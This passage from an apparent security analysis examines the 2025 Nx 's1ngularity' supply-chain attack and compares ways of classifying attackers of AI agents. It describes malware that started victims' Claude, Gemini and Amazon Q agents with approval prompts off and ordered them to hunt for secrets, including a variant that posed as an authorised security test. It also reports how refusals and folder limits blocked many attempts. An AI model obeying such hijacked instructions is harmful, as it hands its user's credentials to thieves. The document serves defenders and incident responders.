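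| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | More than 700 organisations potentially affected | Google, quoted by CyberScoop | Thief exported Salesforce data and read some email | High: the tokens belonged to a chat agent's connections, though nobody deceived the agent |
| Fake AI crawlers, July to August 2026 | 824 addresses sharing six crawler names | GreyNoise | None: no file confirmed as returned | Low: AI companies' names were a disguise |
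| Decoy cloud keys, August to September 2026 | More than 50 sets of decoy credentials | hrbrmstr | Attempts only, all refused by Amazon's AI service | Medium: thieves also looked for coding agents' settings |
| Six-hour campaign, second quarter of 2026 | Thousands of credentials | Google, reported by Riley | Theft confirmed, later use not described | Low: the agents worked for the attacker |
| Codex package, 2026 | About 29,000 npm downloads a week, plus more than 60,000 mobile installations | The Next Web | Package sent tokens to an outside address; later use not described | High: the tokens opened coding-agent accounts |
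| React2Keys, November 2026 | More than 50,000 credentials from over 19,000 servers | CloudSEK | Thief ran AI requests at victims' expense | High for the Claude Code tokens, whose number is unknown |

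## Attacks that combine methods, and other ways to classify attackers

In August 2025, someone stole the token for publishing Nx, a free program that developers use to build and test large software projects, and released versions containing malware. The malware copied credentials from developers' computers and tried to use the coding agents installed there to find more. Researchers call the attack s1ngularity, after the GitHub repositories where the stolen data appeared. It is a good test of the division of attackers into four types because it combined several kinds of access.

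### How a thief took over Nx

On 21 August the Nx team added an automatic check to its GitHub project that printed the title of each proposed change. OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), which reproduces the team's security advisory, explains that the check passed the title to a command shell, which would run any command the title contained. Anyone could propose a change, and the check ran with a token that had write access to the project.

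Someone pointed out the flaw on X that night. The team saw the post the next afternoon and removed the check from the main branch within half an hour. But older branches still contained it, and GitHub used the version on whichever branch a proposal targeted. The team believes that on 24 August the thief submitted a proposal to an old branch and put commands in the proposal's title. The commands started a doctored copy of the project's publishing process, which sent the npm publishing token to an outside address.

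The thief began releasing malicious versions at 6:32 p.m. Eastern time on 26 August. Users reported the problem on GitHub at 8:30, a team member noticed at 9:58, and npm removed the bad versions of the main package at 10:44. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the team's own account, says people install Nx about 6 million times a week. At that rate, people would have installed it roughly 150,000 times in those four hours, though many of those installations would have been of older, safe versions.

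Two existing protections did not stop the attack. Maintainers needed a second factor to log in, but the publishing token worked without one. Recent versions of Nx carried provenance, a signed record of where a package was built. The malicious versions had none, but people could still install them from npm.

Some victims had never used Nx in a project. They had Nx Console, an extension for the VS Code editor, which installed the latest release of Nx only to check its version number, so opening the editor was enough to run the malware.

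### What the victims' agents did

The malware ran as soon as someone installed the package. It collected environment variables and GitHub and npm tokens, then posted them in a new public repository under the victim's own account. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* suggests that the thief did this to stay hidden, since it required no server that investigators could trace.

The malware also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. It started any it found with the approval prompts switched off and told the agent to list files that might contain secrets. The thief changed this instruction during the attack. One version asked for cryptocurrency wallets and keys, another presented the search as an authorised security test, and a third asked for configuration files. The mention of a security test led to refusals.

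Most of these searches failed, and overall the agents helped the thief take data in under a quarter of cases. About half of the victims in Wiz's sample had at least one of the three tools. Claude refused in almost a quarter of its interactions, and a default rule confining Gemini to the project folder stopped almost a quarter of Gemini's interactions. Other agents had run out of credit or had faulty settings. Many agents searched only Nx's folder, so the thief received 14 or 15 harmless files.

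GitGuardian's *The Nx "s1ngularity" Attack* (2025) reports a similar success rate from a separate analysis. AI tools were present on 33% of the infected systems. The malware tried to use one on 366 systems, and only 95 of those (26%) produced the requested list. GitGuardian thinks many of the agents refused. Wiz's breakdown suggests that refusals were only part of the reason, and that the attack would have succeeded more often if the victims' tools had been properly set up. Gemini's folder limit is a more dependable safeguard than a refusal, although malware that can start an agent may also be able to change its limits.

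The agents also added little to the theft, because the malware read the most useful tokens directly. Wiz found fewer than 100 working secrets in the 20,000 files taken after the agents' searches, while the attack as a whole exposed more than 2,000. Most of the secrets in the files were for AI services and cloud platforms.

### What happened to the stolen credentials

Wiz counted more than 1,700 people whose secrets appeared in public. GitHub soon took the repositories down, but more than 24 hours later, almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked. GitHub revoked most of them between 29 and 30 August, which reduced the share that still worked to about 5%.

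By then, someone had used the tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz found at least 480 affected accounts and more than 6,700 repositories, while GitGuardian counted 10,767 repositories. GitGuardian's count may be higher because it continuously records GitHub activity, including files that are later deleted. GitGuardian also found 11,168 working secrets in the newly public repositories, about ten times as many as in the original theft. A few days later, someone used two compromised accounts to publish more than 500 repositories from a single organisation.

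Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes an attack on one company. An employee opened an editor that had Nx Console, and the malware stole the employee's GitHub token. An attacker whom Google calls UNC6426 used the token to find the credentials of a service account, which the company's software used to log in to GitHub. The company's GitHub projects could also deploy software to Amazon's cloud through a role that could create other roles. The attacker used that role to create an administrator role, then accessed stored files, shut down live servers and databases, and made the company's internal code public. The attacker went from the stolen token to administrator rights in less than 72 hours.

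The stolen npm tokens also led to more poisoned packages. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud* (2025) links the Nx theft directly to a worm that appeared that September. Whenever the worm found an npm token, it published infected versions of every package the token could reach. ramimac's *Shai-Hulud* (2025) confirms that the worm's attacker used npm tokens leaked in the Nx attack. The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026) reports that a year later the worm was searching 469 locations for credentials, including AI tool settings.

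### Labelling the steps and breaking the chain

The table gives each step the closest of the four labels and a defence that would have stopped it.

| Step | Closest kind | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Put commands in the title of a proposed change | Environment poisoner | Give the check a read-only token |
| Steal the npm publishing token | Credential harvester | Publish without a stored token |
| Release malicious versions of Nx | Configuration abuser | Wait a day before installing new versions |
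| Start victims' agents with approval prompts off | Configuration abuser | Confine agents to the project folder |
| Copy tokens from victims' computers | Credential harvester | Keep tokens in a password manager that supplies them only when needed |
| Publish private code and enter cloud accounts | Credential harvester | Cancel leaked tokens immediately and narrow the cloud role |

Confining the agents would have stopped only their own search, because the malware was also copying tokens without them. Any of the other defences would have stopped the attack or made it much less damaging, at least for the people using that defence. A company that waited a day before installing new versions would have avoided the malicious ones, which were available for just over four hours.

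The Nx team now publishes its packages without a stored token and requires a person to approve each release with a second factor. It had not applied the approval rule to Nx Console, and in May 2026 a thief released a malicious version of that extension. Hsu's *Postmortem* traces the incident to a contributor who had installed an infected package from TanStack, another collection of JavaScript tools, 77 minutes after its release. The contributor's project was set to wait until seven days after a package's release before installing it, but the project's old version of pnpm, the program that installs packages, didn't support the setting and ignored it without warning.

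The TanStack packages also had valid provenance, because the thief released them through TanStack's own publishing system. Checking provenance would have exposed the bad versions of Nx in 2025 but not these. Hsu lists four weaknesses behind the May incident and writes that "Removing any one would have broken the chain". That is true of the route this thief took, but a blocked thief may well try another.

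### Why the labels fit positions better than people

Some of the labels in the table fit only loosely. An ordinary command shell ran the hostile title, and Nx is not an add-on for an agent. The stolen publishing token was a software project's credential, not an agent's. The attack did not involve an AI agent until the malware reached a developer's computer.

A label based on where an attack starts also depends on the victim, so victims of the same attack can accurately label it differently. For the Nx team, the attack started with text that a stranger wrote in a title. For a developer, it started with an infected package, and for an organisation whose private code appeared online, with a member's stolen token.

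The labels also don't show how many people took part. One person may have carried out every step up to the theft of victims' tokens, but nearly 1,400 repositories of stolen data were public at the peak, so anyone could have copied the tokens. Google attributes the poisoned package to an "unknown threat group" and uses a separate name for the attacker who entered the company's cloud. That attacker gave the company's repositories the same distinctive name as the other published ones, which suggests a connection, but the name is easy to copy. In the May 2026 case, Hsu found that the contributor's stolen token was used with one set of tools and then, four days later, with another, so the first thief may have sold it.

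In other cases, one group moves between positions. According to Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* (2026), TeamPCP uses credentials stolen by its poisoned packages to enter cloud systems and find a way to the next victim. Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached* reports that the group also used a malicious VS Code extension to get into a GitHub employee's computer and copy internal code. Calling TeamPCP either a configuration abuser or a credential harvester would describe only part of what it does. The group has also published its tools and offered a bounty for the largest attack that uses them, so someone else may carry out the next attack with those tools.

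A credential harvester can also get credentials by paying an insider. Google Cloud describes criminals who paid contractors for access to the contractors' clients. The contractors handed over browser logs that contained session cookies. A client in this position needs to revoke the cookies to lock out the buyer, and also end the contractor's access to prevent another sale.

It is therefore safer to say that an attacker is in a credential harvester's position than to call them a credential harvester. Defenders can then use the label to identify a defence without guessing who is responsible or what they will do next.

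The division still lacks a good place for someone who attacks the suppliers of ordinary software. Adding a fifth kind would fix this and draw attention to precautions such as waiting before installing new releases. The kitchen shop can probably manage without it, because such an attack will reach the shop as an altered setting or a stolen key, which the existing kinds cover. A software company that installs hundreds of packages a week has a stronger reason to add it.

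### Two classifications of the same attack

Kim and colleagues sort attackers by the access they have during the attack, not while they prepare it. An external adversary can only change things the agent may read or use, a user-level adversary can give it input directly, and an internal adversary can reach parts such as its memory or model. Dehghantanha uses five classes: outsiders who send the agent prompts, people who control content it reads, supply-chain attackers, insiders, and attackers who have taken over a service the agent relies on.

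Neither work classifies the Nx attack, so the table applies their definitions to it.

| Part of the attack | Kim and colleagues | Dehghantanha |
|---|---|---|
| Thief steals the publishing token | Preparation, so unclassified | Supply-chain attacker |
| Infected package reaches a developer | External adversary | Supply-chain attacker |
| Malware gives the developer's agent an order | User-level adversary | Supply-chain attacker |
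| Someone uses a stolen token to enter a company's cloud | No class, because no agent is involved | Compromised service, but only if the company's agents rely on it |

Describing the attacker as an external adversary who becomes a user-level one is useful to agent designers. Once malware can send the agent instructions as its user, filtering web pages and documents doesn't help, and the designer has to limit what even the user can make the agent do. Dehghantanha's single label is more useful to someone choosing suppliers or deciding how quickly to install their updates.

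Kim and colleagues' classification works less well for credential theft. A support worker with a valid login and a thief with that worker's session cookie both count as user-level adversaries, although the shop would deal with them differently. The classification has no category for a thief who uses the shop's payment key without interacting with the agent.

Dehghantanha's classes handle suppliers better. The Drift thief would count as having compromised a service, so customers would know right away to look at Salesloft. But Dehghantanha's definition of an insider leaves out some employees, who end up in a class meant for outsiders with no special access.

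Dehghantanha also proposes drawing an attack as a graph. Each arrow leads from one stage to the next and is labelled with the technique used and the condition it depends on, such as a token with write access. A defender can then look for the transition that is easiest to block. For a long attack like the one on Nx, the graph is more useful than any single label, but it takes more work and requires a fairly complete account of what happened.

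### Sorting threats instead of attackers

Baek and colleagues classify threats, not the people behind them. They describe each threat with four sets of labels:

T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩

S is the part of the system affected, B is the boundary the threat crosses, P is the security property it violates, and A is the arrangement of agents in which researchers have tested it. Each set can hold several labels. For the malicious package, S would include the supply chain and the agent's tools, B would be the boundary between supplier and agent, and P would include confidentiality and authorisation. A describes experiments, so the incident alone doesn't determine its labels.

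The labels for these 32 threat families can help a company plan its tests. A company that has tested its agents only with hostile prompts, for example, can use the supply-chain rows to find what it has missed. The labels are less useful during an incident because they leave out the order of events. In the Nx attack, a stolen token led to a poisoned package, which led to more stolen tokens. The labels would be the same if the package had come first, but investigators would need to start in a different place.

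They also don't distinguish an employee who abuses a token from someone who stole it, if both affect the same systems in the same way. The distinction is very important to the employer, though it makes little difference when planning tests.

Sophos's aim is simpler: to label a new incident quickly and unambiguously so that it reaches the right people. It expects attacks that use AI to come in greater volume, but expects existing detection tools to catch many of them. It recommends dealing with attacks that target AI mainly through policy and secure design.

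The Nx attack fits both descriptions. Its malware called on an AI model while it ran, which is a malicious use of AI. Sophos also has a category for coding agents that install a compromised package while working, and OSV mentions AI agents among the less obvious ways that Nx could have reached a computer. An incident team can apply both labels, as long as nobody counts the attack twice in the yearly figures. An employee who misuses the company's agent is harder to classify, because Sophos has no category for insiders.

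### Sorting by identity and by resources

Police and intelligence agencies usually want to know whether an attacker is a criminal, a state or an activist. A company may need to know too, because paying a ransom to a group under sanctions can be illegal, and a spy is more likely than a thief to return after losing access. Knowing who the attacker is can also help the company predict what will happen to stolen data, since a criminal might sell it, an activist might publish it, and a spy would probably keep it secret.

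Those expectations are often wrong. Google Cloud reports that 45% of the intrusions it studied in the second half of 2025 ended in data theft with no immediate attempt at extortion, and that the culprits included both criminals and spies. It also attributes, with moderate confidence, a financially motivated theft of several million dollars in cryptocurrency to a North Korean state group. The attackers persuaded a developer to download a file, and the developer ran the malicious code inside it while working on the file in an AI-assisted editor.

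Different kinds of attacker also use the same methods. In *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that Amazon has linked a North Korean group to poisoning open-source packages, a method the criminal group TeamPCP also uses. A developer can decide whether to delay new releases without knowing which group is responsible.

The people behind the Nx attack remain unidentified, and their motive is unclear, so defenders have had to respond without knowing which kind of attacker they faced. The malware searched for cryptocurrency wallets, which suggests the attackers wanted money. But they published thousands of private repositories with no reported ransom demand, as an activist or a vandal might. The malware also added a shutdown command to victims' terminal settings, and GitGuardian found a link to Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" among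 the encoded data.

Sorting attackers by resources, meaning their skill, time and money, helps an owner decide how much protection to buy. The kitchen shop can reasonably prepare for people who copy known tricks before it prepares for someone who will spend months training a model to attack its agent.

However, these categories are becoming less reliable. Sophos argues that AI gives people with few skills access to more advanced methods, and TeamPCP's published tools have a similar effect. The Nx thief needed very few resources. Someone had already described the flaw publicly, and the thief sent the stolen publishing token to a free website, stored the rest of the stolen data in the victims' own GitHub accounts, and used AI that the victims paid for. The attack reached thousands of developers in one evening, so an owner who expected that only from well-funded attackers would have prepared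 for the wrong ones.
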